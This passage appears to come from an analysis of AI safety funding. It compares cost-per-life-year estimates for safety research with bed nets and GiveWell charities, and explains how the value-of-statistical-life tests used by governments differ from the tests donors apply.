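Logarithmic returns are also only a guess. AI safety may have few proven methods to fund, and Lifland doubted that it had any easy wins. But it doesn't have to do very well to save more lives per dollar than the health-systems programme. With the middle estimate for smaller pandemics, it does so on Ord's forecasts if $120 billion removes at least 1% of the AI risk. On the superforecasters' forecasts, $12 billion, or between six and seven years of giving at the 2026 rate, has to remove at least 1%.

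### What is a researcher's year worth?

The April 2026 forum post *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* estimates the value of researchers' work rather than of extra money. In its low estimate, one researcher saves one life per year of work, which is slightly worse than donating £3,000 a year to effective charities. In its median estimate, a researcher saves one life for every five minutes of work.

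| | Low estimate | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction would come in | 30 years | 10 years |
| Life-years at stake | 83 billion | about 500 billion |
| What the whole field achieves | 1% chance of a 1% cut in risk | 50% chance of a 5% cut in risk |
| Researchers and years of work | 10,000 for 20 years | 2,500 for 5 years |
| Life-years saved per researcher-year | about 40 | 1 million |
| The same, after the corrections below | 6.5 | 51,000 |

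The largest error is that the post's calculation never multiplies by the chance of extinction. A 5% cut in a 10% risk lowers the probability of extinction by half a percentage point, but the post counts it as five percentage points. Correcting this divides both results by 10 if the risk is 10%, and by about 260 if it is the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The median estimate also includes 89 billion life-years for people not yet born and 15 extra years of life for everyone else. Removing both, and using the same spread of ages as before, cuts the life-years at stake to 254 billion. The low estimate understates the life-years at stake because it assumes that everyone has exactly 40 years left, so after 30 years each person has only ten. A realistic spread of ages would raise the total from 83 billion to about 130 billion.

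These results are averages across the field, but someone choosing a career needs to know how much one more researcher adds. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* raised this objection to a similar calculation, noting that 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of success of 1,000. If every doubling of the field beyond its first 100 people helps equally, an extra researcher adds about 31% as much as the average researcher in a field of 2,500, and about 22% as much in a field of 10,000.

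If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, then after all these corrections AI safety work costs about $13 per life-year saved on the median inputs and $142,000 on the low ones. Bed nets cost about $75 per life-year if $4,500 saves a child with 60 years left to live. The range for AI safety is too wide to show whether it is more cost-effective than bed nets, mostly because the post's two guesses about what the field will achieve differ by a factor of 250.

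Some commenters doubted that most AI safety researchers work on extinction risk, and the post's author expects some of the work to do harm. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* uses a more detailed calculator and finds that the chance of catastrophe matters most. Using the experts' 3% chance of extinction instead of the superforecasters' 0.38% makes that input about eight times larger.

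### Why a project can pass one test and fail another

Suppose an AI safety project costs $10 million and prevents ten expected deaths. A government that values each life at $10 million counts $100 million in benefits, so the project passes a cost-benefit test with a benefit-cost ratio of 10. A donor could prevent 2,000 deaths by giving the same $10 million to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000.

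The value of a statistical life (VSL) reflects what Americans, who are rich, will pay to make themselves a little safer. A donor's test instead compares a project with the best other use of the money anywhere in the world. According to *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?*, GiveWell's 2025 estimates for its top charities were $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved.

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* raised this gap as an objection to Jones's case for large AI safety budgets. The post's author replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, who use the VSL and answer to their own citizens. This is a good defence of Jones, because a government that rejects an AI safety programme is unlikely to send the money to malaria charities instead, but the objection still applies to donors who could give to those charities.

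For worldwide risks, the gap is much smaller than the commenter's factor of 2,000. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so a project that prevents one expected American death from a global catastrophe prevents about 25 deaths worldwide. Such a project is as cost-effective as the $5,000 charity if it costs $124,000 per American life saved. The most the government will spend per American life is therefore about 80 times the donor's limit. Shulman and Thornley's package falls between the two limits, at $80,000 per life worldwide, or 16 times the charity's cost.

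The donor's bar also moves as charities raise more money. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. It sets its bar so that it expects to fund everything above it (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). In 2026 it lowered the bar from 8 times its benchmark to 6, so it now accepts programmes that cost a third more for the same benefit. Most of what it funds is still well above the bar. But for a donor who would otherwise pay for the least cost-effective programme GiveWell funds, AI safety, biosecurity or nuclear work now has a slightly lower bar to beat.
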